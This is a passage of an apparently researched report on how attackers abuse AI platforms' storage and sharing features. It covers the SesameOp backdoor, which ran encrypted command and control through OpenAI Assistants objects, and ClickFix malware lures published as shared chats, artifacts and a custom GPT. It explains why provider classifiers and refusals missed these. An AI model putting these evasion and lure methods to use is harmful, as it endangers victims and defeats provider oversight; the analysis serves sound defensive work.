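# Abuse of the storage, sharing and configuration features of AI platforms, and why providers' safety checks miss it

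## What an AI platform stores and where its safety checks run

An AI platform is the whole service that a company runs around an AI model. The model takes in text, images or other data and produces an answer, a process called inference. The platform also includes user accounts, file storage, saved conversations, settings for custom assistants, and public web pages where customers can show what they have made. These are non-model features, which store, label, configure or publish something and can work without the model producing any output.

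Attackers have abused the storage and sharing features of AI platforms. In 2025 Microsoft's incident responders found malware, which they named SesameOp, that fetched its commands from storage on OpenAI's platform. Other attackers have planted harmful instructions on pages that AI companies host under their own web addresses. Most safety checks on these platforms examine a model's inputs and outputs, so they have much less to examine when a customer only saves a note and reads it back. How serious this gap is depends on what a platform stores and when each check runs.

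### The parts of a platform

Chatbot users see little of the service beyond a text box and a list of old chats. Software developers reach the same models through an application programming interface (API), a set of web addresses to which their programs send requests. Each address, or endpoint, does one job, such as running a model or saving a file. The developer opens an account and creates an access key, a long secret string that the program includes with every request. The platform accepts requests from any program with a valid key, so computers in different places can open the same account's storage.

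A stored object is anything the platform keeps for a customer, including files, vector stores, threads and assistant configurations. A vector store is a searchable collection of uploaded documents that a model can consult. A help-desk bot might use one to find the right page of a manual. A thread is a saved series of messages that lets a user resume a chat later. OpenAI now calls its nearest equivalent a conversation. An assistant configuration is the name, description, instructions and tools that define a custom assistant, such as one that answers only questions about returns and can look up an order number.

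Metadata is data, such as names, labels, times and counts, that describes an object or account and is distinct from its content. The platform fills in some of it, such as the time of creation, and customers write the rest. According to OpenAI's *Create a conversation* reference page, a customer can attach up to sixteen labels to a conversation, each with a value of up to 512 characters, which is enough for a short paragraph. The sample request in OpenAI's *Create vector store* makes a store with a name and no documents, and the platform marks it as complete. A customer can therefore put a message in a label or in the name of an empty store, and anyone who assumes metadata is harmless would miss it.

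Users can share some stored objects outside their account. A shared link is a public web address on the provider's domain that shows a user's conversation or page to anyone who opens it. ChatGPT users can also publish custom assistants, which OpenAI calls GPTs, in a public directory. Several platforms host small web pages and apps that users build with the model's help.

OpenAI divides the data it keeps from its API into two categories. Application state is the data a feature must keep in order to work, such as a saved conversation. Abuse monitoring logs are the records OpenAI needs to enforce its usage policies, and they may contain prompts, responses and data derived from them, such as the results of automated classifiers. Microsoft, which sells OpenAI's models through its Azure cloud, makes a similar distinction. In the Microsoft blog post *Data Storage in Azure OpenAI Service*, Agustinmantaras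 (2025) tells customers to think of stored data and the content safety system as separate. Agustinmantaras also warns that clearing a chat on the screen leaves the thread in storage until the customer sends a separate deletion request.

### A question to the model

Suppose a garden centre has a chat box on its website. When a visitor types a question, the garden centre's program sends it to the AI platform with an access key and the name of the model to use. The platform checks the key and the status of the account. Automated checks called input–output classifiers then examine the prompt and the model's output for prohibited content. Microsoft's platform, for example, evaluates both in real time for several kinds of harmful content and filters whatever crosses the configured threshold.

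With GPT-5, OpenAI also began grading requests by risk, mainly for biology and chemistry. If a request looks risky, the platform can withhold the answer while it runs further checks, and the user sees no text if the answer fails them. Some cybersecurity requests also go through additional checks, according to OpenAI's *Additional safety checks for biological and cybersecurity requests*.

Providers can also check for misuse after the answer has been sent. Microsoft uses algorithms to look for recurring content or behaviour that suggests misuse. When they find it, the company may take a sample of the customer's prompts and answers for review, first by another AI model and then by people if necessary. At OpenAI, an organisation whose requests repeatedly score as high-risk gets an error and a warning email. If the requests continue, usually past seven days, it loses access to GPT-5. The garden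 centre can protect itself against one bad visitor by attaching a safety identifier, a stable code for each of its own users, to every request, so that OpenAI can block that user alone.

### A note in storage

The garden centre's program sends a note to the conversation endpoint as a reminder to call the same visitor back on Tuesday about the greenhouse. OpenAI lets this request carry up to twenty items, some labels and, optionally, a safety identifier. The request has no field for a model, because no model will run. The platform checks the key, saves the note, and returns a reference code and a time. On Tuesday a different program with the same key retrieves the note. OpenAI's *Create items* describes a separate function that either program can use to add more.

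No inference has occurred, so there is no prompt or answer for the filters that Microsoft describes to check. If somebody later asks the model a question in that conversation, the note may become part of a prompt, and the filters would presumably check it then. Until then, a program can fetch the note as ordinary text.

By default, OpenAI generates abuse monitoring logs for all use of its API features, so it should have some record of saves and reads as well as of questions. It is less clear what the company does with those records. On the reference page for the function, OpenAI describes the safety identifier as a tool for detecting abuse but doesn't mention any check of content when it is saved, though one may still run. OpenAI's *Transparency & content moderation* lists classifiers, reasoning models, blocklists and hash-matching (comparing a file's digital fingerprint with those of known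 illegal files) among the company's methods for finding violations. These methods could cover stored text, but the list doesn't show whether they do.

OpenAI runs hash-matching and a classifier on content that users upload to its products to detect child sexual abuse material. These checks aren't designed to find a malware operator's commands, but they show that a provider can inspect uploads without waiting for the model to respond.

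Penalties such as losing access to GPT-5 or having an identifier blocked from OpenAI's models don't affect an attacker who never calls a model. Blocking the whole account would, and OpenAI reserves the right to do so, but something must first draw attention to the account.

Platforms check what users publish more closely than what they store privately. OpenAI's *DSA Transparency Report*, which covers most of 2024 under the EU's Digital Services Act, describes how the company runs a version of its moderation model, a classifier for harmful text and images, on shared ChatGPT conversations and custom GPTs. OpenAI checks a GPT when its builder first makes it shareable and again when the builder submits it to the public directory. The company can disable shared links, and it uses a specialised classifier to look for directory entries that impersonate known brands. It also accepts user reports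 about problematic shared chats.

The weak point is probably what the moderation model looks for. OpenAI lists harassment, self-harm, sexual content involving minors, and violence as examples of its categories. A page of installation instructions can contain none of these, even if the last step installs malware. OpenAI's human investigators do search for scams, but they will always lag behind because a page can go up in a minute.

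### How much of the work the model does

Kinds of abuse on AI platforms differ in how much the model contributes. In the most familiar kind, the model does the harmful work itself, such as writing a phishing email or fixing a bug in malware. Classifiers that check the model's inputs and outputs suit this kind well, at least in principle, because the harmful text has to pass through them.

In another class of abuse, the model relays data. Malware might ask a chatbot with web access to fetch a page the attacker controls and repeat its contents, so that the attacker's commands arrive inside an ordinary-looking answer. This involves inference, so the classifiers can process all of the text, but they may still flag nothing because a summary of an innocuous-looking web page contains little that anyone would prohibit.

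Some abuse does not require the model. An attacker can leave a message in a stored thread for an infected computer to pick up, much as two people might share an email account and write to each other in its drafts folder. The provider could see the account and the times of the saves and reads, and could read the stored text unless the attacker had encrypted it. There would be no prompt to the model for the provider to inspect.

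Some cases seem to fit both relaying and this last class, which is why the word "necessary" is there. For example, a criminal might get a chatbot to write tidy instructions for freeing up disk space, with a harmful command among the steps, and then publish the conversation as a shared link. Security researchers call this trick ClickFix: it persuades people to paste and run a harmful command on their own computer. It looks like relaying because the model has passed the attacker's command into the page. But the criminal could have typed the same page by hand, and the platform supplied something more valuable than the text, a web address that victims trust.

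Both descriptions seem right, and they suggest different remedies. A more accurate output classifier might stop the model from repeating the command, while a check on the shared page would work no matter who wrote the page.

### Command and control through trusted services

The mailbox arrangement is a form of command and control, the channel by which an attacker sends orders to infected machines and receives results. Malware on an office computer is often of limited use until its operator can direct it, for example to copy certain files, try a password or stay inactive for a week. In the simplest design, the malware contacts a server that the attacker has rented. Defenders have become fairly good at spotting this. They share lists of malicious addresses and distrust newly registered domains, and they can ask the hosting company to shut the server down.

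Attackers responded years ago by moving the channel onto services that office computers already contact, such as webmail, cloud storage, chat apps and code-sharing sites. The traffic is encrypted and goes to a reputable address that a company can't block without disrupting its own staff's work. The attacker also gets reliable storage that somebody else maintains.

An AI company's API now offers attackers most of the same advantages, because so much ordinary business software calls one all day. From inside the victim's network, malware fetching a command from a stored thread and a program asking for help with a spreadsheet may both appear as encrypted connections to the same domain. The provider, however, can see which endpoint each program called and with which key. The attacker also takes a risk, because the malware needs working credentials to reach the account, and an analyst who finds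 them can tell the provider exactly which account to investigate.

### The end of the Assistants API

The features SesameOp used were part of OpenAI's Assistants API, a set of endpoints for building custom assistants with stored threads. OpenAI warned developers in August 2025 that it would remove the API a year later (*Deprecations*), and it did so on August 26, 2026, the date given in its *Assistants migration guide*. Microsoft set the same retirement date for its Azure version, in a notice that a customer, Delgado (2026), quotes in full in *Will Azure OpenAI Assistants API specifically be deprecated on August 26th?*.

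The removal did not take everything with it. In *Recovering an Assistant's instructions after the Assistants API shutdown* (2026), a discussion on OpenAI's developer forum, a user whose help bot had died the day before found that every request for the old assistant returned an error, while the vector store behind it was "untouched and readable". The other kinds of object have close equivalents:

| Object in the Assistants API | What it held | Nearest current feature at OpenAI |
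|---|---|---|
| Thread | Messages | Conversation, which can also hold tool calls and their outputs |
| Run | One execution of an assistant on a thread | Response |
| Assistant | Instructions, tools and choice of model | Reusable agent |
| File, vector store | Documents | The same features, still in service |

The row for assistants leaves out an intermediate step, in which OpenAI told developers to turn each assistant into a "prompt", a saved configuration that they could create only by hand in the company's web dashboard. OpenAI later scheduled prompts for shutdown as well, on November 30, 2026, and advised developers to keep such text in their own code. A reply in *Recovering an Assistant's instructions after the Assistants API shutdown* concluded that the company was phasing out the storage of instructions, which seemed reasonable for about two weeks.

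On September 10, OpenAI opened a public beta of the Agents API, described in *Introducing the Agents API* (2026). Developers can again save a configuration on OpenAI's servers. According to OpenAI's *Agents*, a reusable agent has a name, instructions, tools and customer-written labels, and a program can create, list, update or delete it. OpenAI also retains the state of each agent's sessions so that work can continue later. Threads still exist under that name in ChatKit, OpenAI's kit for building chat windows. *Create a conversation* documents a conversation object with customer-written metadata on Microsoft's platform.

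Retiring the Assistants API therefore closed the endpoints that SesameOp relied on, but the same kind of abuse is still possible. If anything, the new containers accept more kinds of data than the old threads did. Billing may not give much warning either. OpenAI charges for the tokens (the units of text a model processes) and tools that agents use but adds no fee for the Agents API itself, so an agent that somebody creates and relabels but never runs should barely show up on an invoice.

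## An incident investigation: the SesameOp backdoor

SesameOp is the clearest public example of an attacker using an AI platform purely for storage. Microsoft's Detection and Response Team, which helps organisations respond to serious break-ins, found it in July 2025 in a network where intruders had been present for several months. Microsoft published its analysis on November 3, 2025, and concluded that the intruders wanted long-term access for espionage.

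### How the investigators reached it

The investigation began inside the victim's network, where the team found web shells, small programs hidden on internal servers that run any command they receive. Other malicious programs were sending them commands from inside tools belonging to Visual Studio, Microsoft's software for programmers. The intruders had tampered with these tools to make them load malicious code. The investigators then searched for other Visual Studio tools that loaded unusual files, and found files that could connect the web shells to the outside world. One of these files led to SesameOp, a backdoor, which is a program that gives an intruder lasting access.

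SesameOp had two parts, a heavily disguised loader and the backdoor it started. The backdoor contained an access key to an OpenAI account. Unless its settings specified another route, it sent its requests through the computer's default web proxy, so its connections would have left the network the same way as ordinary web traffic.

Microsoft reports that the intruders had been in the network for several months, but doesn't say when SesameOp arrived or when the OpenAI account was opened. The OpenAI channel could have run for most of that period or only for the last few weeks of it. The security company Field Effect goes further than Microsoft in *SesameOp malware uses OpenAI API for covert command and control*, crediting the channel with helping the intruders to persist for several months. As Field Effect notes, Microsoft also did not identify the victim or attribute the attack to any group,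 so outsiders can't fill in the dates from other reporting.

### What the attacker stored

The malware and its operator communicated by leaving text for each other in an OpenAI account they both used, and never contacted each other directly. They stored the text in four non-model features, ignoring each feature's intended purpose.

| Feature | Ordinary use | Use in SesameOp | What OpenAI could have seen |
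|---|---|---|---|
| Vector store | Documents for a model to search | The name recorded an infected machine | Stores with names derived from computer names |
| Assistant description | A note on what the assistant is for | A status flag | The same few words on one assistant after another |
| Assistant instructions | Text that tells a model how to behave | A pointer to a message | Reference codes where sentences would normally be |
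| Thread | The history of a chat | Orders and results | Encrypted messages and the times of saves and reads |

The vector stores worked as a register. When the malware started on a new computer, it added a store named after that machine, so the operator could see which computers had checked in. Nothing in Microsoft's description suggests that anyone put documents in these stores.

The malware and its operator used the assistants to signal each other. Each assistant's description held one of three flags: the malware should stay quiet for a while, an order was waiting for it, or a result was ready for the operator. The instructions, where a developer would expect to find a chatbot's character and rules, such as "answer politely and only discuss returns", held the location of the relevant message in a thread.

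The threads carried the orders and the results. The attacker had encrypted both, so OpenAI could have stored and displayed them but not understood them. The malware decrypted and ran each order on the infected computer, then saved the result as a new message in the same thread.

After collecting an order, the malware deleted the message and the assistant that pointed to it. Orders therefore stayed in the account only until the infected machine picked them up, so someone browsing the storage might have found very few. Microsoft doesn't describe what happened to the results after the operator read them. How much OpenAI could reconstruct later would depend on its logs, which neither company has discussed publicly.

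### An account that ran no model

The Assistants API called a model only when a customer started a run, which *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists as a separate object from the assistant and the thread. Until then, the assistant and thread were just saved records. An assistant's configuration includes a choice of model, so the assistants in this account probably specified a model that was never called.

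Two kinds of evidence support the conclusion that no inference took place. First, Microsoft analyzed the malware and found that it did not use OpenAI's model execution features, although one of its components had "OpenAIAgent" in its name. That analysis covers only the infected end of the channel, so it cannot rule out that the operator at the other end was asking a model for help through the same account.

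The evidence on this second possibility comes from the account's history. After a joint investigation with OpenAI, Microsoft reported that the account had made only "limited API calls" and had otherwise used none of OpenAI's models or services. An OpenAI spokesperson was slightly more cautious, saying in a statement added to Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Assistants API Exploited in 'SesameOp' Backdoor* on November 6 that the company had found no evidence that its models were used. Neither company gave the number of calls or the period they covered, so "limited" could mean dozens or many thousands.

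With no inference, the usual safeguards had nothing to act on.

Model refusal is the safety check that most users have encountered. A model trained to decline harmful requests does so while composing an answer, but in this account nobody asked for an answer, so the quality of the training made no difference.

Prompt classifiers check the text a customer sends to the model. Some of SesameOp's text was in fields that normally become part of a prompt (the assistant's instructions and the thread's messages), but the attacker never started a run, so the text stayed in storage. If the attacker had started one, OpenAI's checks would presumably have covered that text, but it consisted of a reference code and some encrypted data, neither of which looks much like a request for something prohibited.

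Output classifiers had nothing to check because the model generated no text. The infected computers produced the results in the threads, and OpenAI's servers only saved them in the same place as chat messages.

Human reviewers at AI companies mostly see what automated systems send them, and those systems would not normally send an account with no flagged text. Even if a reviewer had opened this account, the orders and results would have been unreadable, and a reviewer whose job is to judge content might well have closed the case. A reviewer who looked at the account's activity could have found grounds for suspicion, because developers rarely create a stream of assistants, delete many of them and never run any. Finding that pattern requires monitoring what an account does, in addition to the text it contains.

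Running the existing classifiers over everything customers store would probably not have caught SesameOp either, because its messages were encrypted. OpenAI could treat encrypted text as suspicious, but some honest customers have good reasons to encrypt what they store with other companies.

None of this says anything about how accurate OpenAI's classifiers are. They might be excellent, and SesameOp would still have gone past them.

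### The response

Microsoft shared its findings with OpenAI, which identified and disabled an API key and an account that the attacker was thought to be using. The key was embedded in the malware, so every copy with that key would have lost its channel at once. This helped the defenders because OpenAI could act alone as soon as it knew which account to look for.

Disabling the account did not remove the intruders from the victim's network, where they still had web shells and tampered tools. They could also have opened another account and built its key into a new copy of the malware. Neither company has said whether the intruders tried this.

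It is a little unclear who owned the account. SecurityWeek's *SesameOp Malware Abuses OpenAI API* calls it the attacker's account, while Microsoft says only that the attacker is believed to have used it, which would also fit a stolen key. It seems more likely to have been the attacker's own, because a working developer's account would probably have shown some use of a model, and this one showed none.

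The vector stores may have been the most valuable thing OpenAI found. If the register worked as Microsoft describes, the account contained a list of infected machines. OpenAI could have counted them and perhaps recognised other victims from the names. Neither Microsoft's report nor OpenAI's statement gives a count or says whether the machines all belonged to one organisation. Publishing the number would have had little downside and would have helped others judge the scale of the operation.

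Microsoft classified the case as misuse of built-in capabilities rather than a vulnerability or a misconfiguration. This seems right, because the attacker had a valid key and every request did what OpenAI's documentation said it would do. But this kind of misuse is harder to deal with than a vulnerability, which the company responsible is expected to fix and which is mostly over once fixed. A feature that works as intended has no bug to fix. The provider can monitor how customers use it, restrict it or withdraw it, but each of these choices affects honest customers too.

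A month after Microsoft's team found SesameOp, OpenAI announced that it would withdraw the Assistants API, and it has since done so. Neither company has presented the withdrawal as a response to the attack, though the timing may suggest a connection. Infosecurity Magazine describes it as the replacement of the Assistants API with the Responses API.

OpenAI's spokesperson also said that "any web service could be abused in this way". This is a fair account of the mechanism, since attackers had long used webmail and cloud storage in the same way, but it is a less convincing reason for an AI company to do nothing special. The statement did not address whether OpenAI monitors its storage as carefully as a file-hosting company does. The spokesperson said that OpenAI was continually strengthening its safeguards but did not name any that apply to stored objects.

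Microsoft advised organisations that might be attacked to review firewall and web server logs, limit which outside services their computers can reach, and set security software to block threats automatically. It also published a search that shows which programs on an organisation's computers connect to OpenAI's API, and on how many devices and days. Field Effect similarly advised looking for frequent or scripted contact with AI services that doesn't fit the organisation's normal work.

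The search is useful, but its results are getting harder to interpret. Nearly all legitimate API traffic comes from scripts, and it is no longer unusual for a programming tool to contact an AI company. An analyst would need to know what each program is for, which is easy in a small accounting firm but very hard in a software company. Microsoft runs an AI platform itself, but its report contains no recommendations for companies that run them.

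### How MITRE classifies the technique

MITRE, an American non-profit organisation, maintains catalogues that give security teams a common vocabulary for attack techniques. One of these, ATLAS, covers attacks that involve AI systems. On December 24, 2025, seven weeks after Microsoft's report, MITRE added to it a technique called AI Service API and a case study of SesameOp.

MITRE's *ATLAS* (2026) lists the technique under command and control and marks it "Realized", meaning attackers have used it in real incidents. It cites only Microsoft's report for the technique. The case study lists the attacker as unknown and maps the whole incident to this one technique, leaving out the web shells and the tampered programming tools.

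MITRE defines the technique as communicating through an AI service's API so that the attacker's commands, and often the results, blend into the service's normal traffic. The definition does not distinguish storage abuse from model use. It covers leaving commands in a stored thread as well as getting a model to repeat them in its answers, as long as the communication goes through the API.

In June 2026 MITRE added a neighbouring technique, AI Service Web Interface, for malware that opens a browser and asks a public chatbot to fetch a page the attacker controls. This one does depend on a model, because the chatbot has to read the page and reply. But MITRE distinguishes the two techniques by how the malware reaches the service, rather than by whether it uses a model. It explains the difference partly by what defenders can do. Someone who uses a public chatbot without logging in has no key or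 account to revoke, so defenders have to look at things like prompts and automated browsing.

The Generate Malicious Commands entry covers attackers who have a model write their commands, and the AI Agent entry covers attackers who take over an AI agent already running on the victim's system. Neither covers malware that only stores its messages with an AI company, so that malware shares the AI Service API entry with malware that relays messages through a model.

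The mixture matters because the two need different defences. Better prompt filtering would not help against SesameOp, but a security team that looks up the technique could reasonably conclude that it would. Several of the general defences in ATLAS also lean towards checking what goes into and out of models. The logging defence, for example, begins with recording models' inputs and outputs, where SesameOp would have left no trace. It also covers data access by AI agents, but SesameOp involved no agent.

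The closest match is Memory Hardening, a defence MITRE wrote to protect agents from tampering. It includes auditing reads and writes to an agent's stored memory and watching for unusually frequent updates. A provider could monitor the objects its customers store in the same way, which would at least have made SesameOp's reads, writes and deletions visible.

D3FEND, MITRE's companion catalogue of defences, links attacks to countermeasures through the digital objects an attack touches, such as files and network traffic. Its page for the technique, which MITRE calls *AI Service API*, lists no such objects so far and invites readers to contribute some.

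ATLAS already divides many of its techniques into sub-techniques, so adding two here, one for stored objects and one for model answers, would be a small change. Researchers could then count the two kinds of case separately, if enough cases occur.

### How much weight one case can bear

In an espionage operation, an attacker ran command and control for the SesameOp backdoor through an AI platform without using a model. The evidence is unusually good, because an analysis of the malware agrees with a check of the account at the provider's end.

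This single known case doesn't show whether one attacker in the world is doing this or hundreds are. Higher numbers are hard to rule out because of how the case was discovered. According to the published reports, Microsoft's team found the backdoor while it was already investigating a break-in on the victim's network, and then contacted OpenAI. OpenAI may have noticed the account earlier through its own monitoring, but neither company says so, and OpenAI would have had some reason to mention it if it had caught an espionage group by itself.

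Even inside the victim's network, investigators found the malware because of the tampered Visual Studio tools and the unusual files they loaded, not because of its connection to OpenAI. An intruder who used the same OpenAI channel but started the malware less conspicuously might have escaped that search. So the absence of other known cases is weaker evidence that such abuse is rare than it would be if somebody were looking for it systematically.

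On the other hand, the practice may be rare. Attackers can leave messages on plenty of other services, many of them free and some with far more users to hide among. The public evidence doesn't favour either explanation by much.

No second public case of the same kind seems to have appeared by early December 2026. By July, MITRE had published twenty-five more case studies numbered after SesameOp, and none describes malware that uses an AI platform's storage without using its model. The newer malware that security companies have tied to AI services does use the model. For instance, *New x47.c Windows Botnet Weaponizes xAI Grok, AI API Draining* (Arghire, 2026) reports that the x47.c botnet has xAI's Grok choose among predefined actions.

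NIK C2 is a closer comparison because it is a command-and-control system that can use OpenAI's API. But Mascellino (2026), in *NIK C2 Malware Can Use Victims' OpenAI Keys for AI Queries*, reports that it uses its victims' keys to query a model. Such malware gives a provider more chances to interfere. Neely (2026), in *When command and control moves into model APIs*, points out that refusals, rate limits and account controls can all interrupt malware that depends on a model's answers. Of these, refusals and limits on model use would not have affected SesameOp.

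After the Assistants API closed, anyone still running SesameOp would have had to rewrite it for one of the newer storage features, and the rewritten version might not resemble the one Microsoft described.

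## Observed campaigns: malware lures published on AI companies' own sites

SesameOp depended on nobody looking inside the account, but other attackers have used AI platforms to publish pages that they wanted many people to see. From December 2025 to September 2026, security companies documented campaigns in which criminals put malware lures on the websites of ChatGPT, Claude (Anthropic's chatbot) and Grok (xAI's), then drew victims to them through search engines, mostly with paid advertisements. Researchers have recorded many more of these cases than cases like SesameOp. The criminals usually used a model in some way, although they could often have done without it.

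### The ClickFix trick

Most of the lures relied on ClickFix, a technique researchers first saw in 2024, according to Zscaler's *ClaudeFix*. The attacker tells the victim to paste a command into the computer's command window (Terminal, on a Mac) to fix a problem or install a program, and the command downloads the malware.

The trick works because victims install the malware themselves. Browsers and operating systems check downloaded files and warn about suspicious ones, but a pasted command can bypass those checks. For example, Huntress notes in *AMOS Stealer Exploits AI Trust* that Apple's Gatekeeper doesn't inspect such commands. Huntress, a security company that monitors its customers' computers for intrusions, investigated several of the cases below.

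Companies define ClickFix differently. Some use the word only for pages with a fake "prove you're human" test. In *LLMShare*, a report for Push Security, Maharaj (2026) treats fake installation guides as a variant called InstallFix. The broader definition is more useful here because the victim does the same thing in each version. Maharaj also reports that victims reached four in five ClickFix attacks in Push's data through search results rather than email, which helps explain why these criminals were willing to pay for ads.

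### Disk-cleaning advice on ChatGPT and Grok

On December 5, 2025, Huntress looked into an alert about AMOS, a program that steals passwords and cryptocurrency from Macs. The investigators traced it to a Google search for how to clear disk space, rather than the phishing email or fake installer they had expected. The user had clicked on a shared ChatGPT conversation near the top of the results, read the advice and run the command in it.

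The conversation looked like ordinary help, with numbered steps and assurances that the procedure would not affect personal data. The researchers found a matching conversation on Grok, and they got malicious results again when they reworded their search. Their report says the incident "is not ClickFix", apparently because the victim saw no fake human-verification test. Huntress' later overview, *The AI Attack Surface*, describes the instructions as "ClickFix-like".

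OpenAI and xAI had each supplied a shared link, and could have seen the full text of the conversations, the accounts that published them and the visits to each page.

It isn't entirely clear how the attackers got the links so high in the results. The original report attributes this to manipulation of Google's ranking, but one of its authors, Jonathan Semon, told IT Brew in *With shared AI chats, malware masquerades as help* that the customer had clicked on a sponsored result. The Eclectic Light Company's *How online search and AI can install malware* (2025) also describes reaching a malicious ChatGPT conversation through a sponsored result. Paid ads therefore seem likely to be the main reason, although the attackers may have used both methods.

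### Six waves of ads, and a move to Claude

Trend Micro's *Threat Actors Abuse claude.ai Shared Chat for ClickFix Malvertising Campaign* gives the most detailed record of a single operation, covering April 8 to June 14, 2026. The attackers used malvertising, which means spreading malware through online ads. They bought Google ads aimed mainly at people looking for AI programming tools such as Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex. Visitors landed on fake download or support pages with a command to paste. On Macs, the malware was MacSync, which steals browser passwords, login cookies and cryptocurrency wallets.

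Trend Micro counted 106 malicious hostnames (the part of a web address that names the site), 92 of them on GitLab Pages, a free web-hosting service. On May 6 the attackers began pointing their ads at shared Claude chats instead, and by the last wave they were using only those chats.

| Wave (2026) | Recorded visits | Average per day | Where the lures were |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 8–13 | 753 | 126 | GitLab Pages |
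| April 14–21 | 246 | 31 | GitLab Pages |
| April 22–28 | 652 | 93 | GitLab Pages |
| April 29–May 5 | 248 | 35 | GitLab Pages |
| May 6–14 | 294 | 33 | Shared Claude chats, except for 5 visits |
| May 21–June 14 | 337 | 13 | Shared Claude chats |
| Total | 2,530 | | |

These figures count visits, although the company's report refers to "victims" throughout. Someone who opened one of the pages and closed it would presumably count the same as someone who ran the command and lost a cryptocurrency wallet. One person may also account for several visits. The published data don't show how many infections resulted, and the number could be anywhere from a handful to a large share of the total.

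Shared Claude chats drew 626 of the visits, about a quarter. Trend Micro calls the move to Claude a significant escalation, and in one sense it was, because victims now saw a genuine Anthropic address and a valid security certificate. But the move didn't bring more traffic; the final wave averaged about a tenth as many visits a day as the first. A larger share of visitors may have trusted the page and run the command, which would have made the change worthwhile for the attackers, or it may have been harder to get the ads past Google by then.

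The attackers seem to have treated the chats as disposable. Trend Micro found at least 45 separate share addresses in the May 6–14 wave and at least 61 in the final one, or roughly six recorded visits per address. The busiest chat had 55 visits. Removing any one chat would have set the attackers back very little.

Public exposure may explain the break between the last two waves. On May 10, security engineer Berk Albayrak publicly described a malicious Claude chat promoted through Google. When Moonlock's *Hackers are using shared Claude chats to drop malware* (2026) came out on May 15, the ads appeared to have stopped, although the chats were still online. Trend Micro recorded no activity from then until May 21, when the attackers returned with new ads and chats.

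They also continued after the study ended. Zscaler saw shared Claude chats delivering the same malware from June 12 to 19 and described the campaign as short-lived. The dates, malware and method overlap, so Zscaler may have seen the end of the operation that Trend Micro had been tracking since April, though neither company makes that connection.

### "Shared by Apple Support"

Some of the Claude chats had a small "Shared by Apple Support" label in the corner. Zscaler thinks the attackers probably set "Apple Support" as the display name on their Claude account. When a user shares a chat, the platform shows the account's display name on the public page.

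A display name is metadata, like the labels and vector store names in SesameOp. It looks too minor to be worth checking, and in most accounts it is. Here the attacker typed two words into a settings field and Anthropic's own page design presented them as the source of the advice. (Apple has no obvious reason to publish guides to installing another company's chatbot, but someone in a hurry to install a program may not stop to think about that.)

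Moonlock, which sells security software for Macs, tested Zscaler's explanation by opening a Claude account under the name "Apple Support". The sign-up required only an email address, with no identity check. This makes Zscaler's explanation very likely, though it doesn't prove that the criminals did the same.

Anthropic could have seen the name as soon as the attacker entered it, but a check that reads only prompts and answers would miss it. The name would also have been harmless on an account that never shared anything.

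### Fake outage notices on ChatGPT

In May 2026 Push Security found a ChatGPT lure that looked like an OpenAI service notice rather than a chat. The attackers made it with a feature that lets users create working web pages as code, display them in ChatGPT and share them. The notice said that the website was temporarily unavailable because of high traffic and that visitors should download the desktop app to continue. According to Maharaj, the download button led to a copy of OpenAI's download page on a domain the attackers controlled.

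The victims had searched for ChatGPT, or for common misspellings of it, and clicked an ad with the real ChatGPT address. They saw a professional-looking error message instead of a chat box. The only visible clues were two buttons above the message, one to show the code behind the page and one to "remix" it.

The outside download page was also hard to investigate. The researchers' automated scanner got a bland website for a virtual-reality company, while ordinary visitors got the fake download. If OpenAI had checked the link with its own automated tool, it might have found nothing wrong. Maharaj also found the ads difficult to reproduce, probably because the attackers limited them to certain places or times.

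eWeek's *ChatGPT Share Links Abused Through Real OpenAI URLs* stresses that nobody had broken into OpenAI. The company was serving a page that a customer had made, as its sharing feature allows. OpenAI could have seen the code, the imitation of its own notices and the link to an outside site. What the download did is less certain. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Attackers Abuse Shared Content for ChatGPT Phishing Campaign*, the payload was unclear, although researchers suspected a program that steals passwords. A notice on Azerbaijan's government cybersecurity site, *Malware campaign abusing ChatGPT shared links detected*, adds that the Windows version checked whether it was running on a real person's computer or in a researcher's test environment.

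The same kind of lure was used again after the pages that Push found were gone. On September 1, ThreatCluster's *Malicious Use of ChatGPT Links to Distribute NetSupport RAT* (2026), an entry on a site that aggregates security news, described another ChatGPT shared link with a false high-traffic message. This one led Windows users into a ClickFix-style attack.

### A fake Claude download page

Anthropic's nearest equivalent to these shared pages is the artifact, a document or small web app that Claude produces and displays beside a chat. Users can publish artifacts at a public address on Claude's domain. In July 2026 someone published one that imitated the download page for Claude's desktop app.

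The attackers advertised the artifact on Bing. According to IT Security Guru's *FakeAgent Campaign* (2026), the ad stood out from other malicious ads for the same search because it pointed to the legitimate Claude domain. A cautious person who compared the addresses would have chosen this one. The link in the artifact led to an outside site and a program called ClaudeDesktop.exe. The program installed SectopRAT, malware that steals files and passwords and gives an attacker remote control.

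Huntress reports that the campaign hit more than 29 organisations, and that most of the activity its analysts saw took place on July 21 and 22. The artifact had more than 7,000 views before Anthropic removed it, according to TechRadar's *Hackers hid dangerous malware on a page hidden in Anthopic's Claude.ai domain*. As with the outage notices, Anthropic could have seen that the page copied its branding and sent visitors elsewhere for a download. It could also have seen thousands of people arriving within two days at a page made by a stranger.

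### "Plus 5.6"

In September 2026 attackers configured a custom GPT on ChatGPT as a lure and named it "Plus 5.6". Plus is one of OpenAI's paid plans and 5.6 looks like a version number. According to The News International's *Report reveals fake ChatGPT model hiding malware* (2026), the attackers chose the name because it suggests an official product. Google ads then sent people who had searched for "chatgpt" to the custom GPT's page.

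Whatever visitors typed, the assistant answered with a "Service Availability Notice", according to Palmer (2026) in *Attackers Combine ChatGPT Feature Abuse With ClickFix to Deliver RAT*. The notice claimed that access on the main site was limited and linked to a "backup domain", which was a page on Google Sites, Google's free website builder. That page imitated the test that the internet company Cloudflare uses to check that visitors are human, and asked the visitor to paste a command. The resulting malware could reach the victim's files, screen, webcam and microphone, according to Keverenge (2026) in *A real ChatGPT page is being used to trick people*.

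Visitors first saw the name the attackers had put in the configuration, and the instructions there presumably made the model give everyone the same notice. OpenAI could have seen both the name and the instructions before anyone visited, and afterwards could have seen the assistant giving the same answer to every question.

OpenAI's classifier for brand impersonation, which covers the public directory of GPTs, is the check best suited to catching a name like "Plus 5.6". It may never have run, because an ad can link straight to a GPT's page without the GPT being listed in the directory, and none of the published accounts mentions the directory.

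Palmer reports at least 40 infections related to this campaign, but only two have been confirmed as coming through ChatGPT. Zorz (2026) explains in *Malicious Custom GPT on chatgpt.com lures users into installing a RAT* that Huntress had responded to at least 40 incidents involving the Google Sites address, and had traced two of them to a custom GPT. Some of the other victims may have come the same way without leaving evidence of it, but the attackers may also have had other routes to the same page.

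### What the model contributed

Unlike SesameOp, most of these campaigns involved some inference. How much the model added to the attack varied.

| Lure | Feature the attackers used | The model's part | What the provider could have seen besides the lure's text |
|---|---|---|---|
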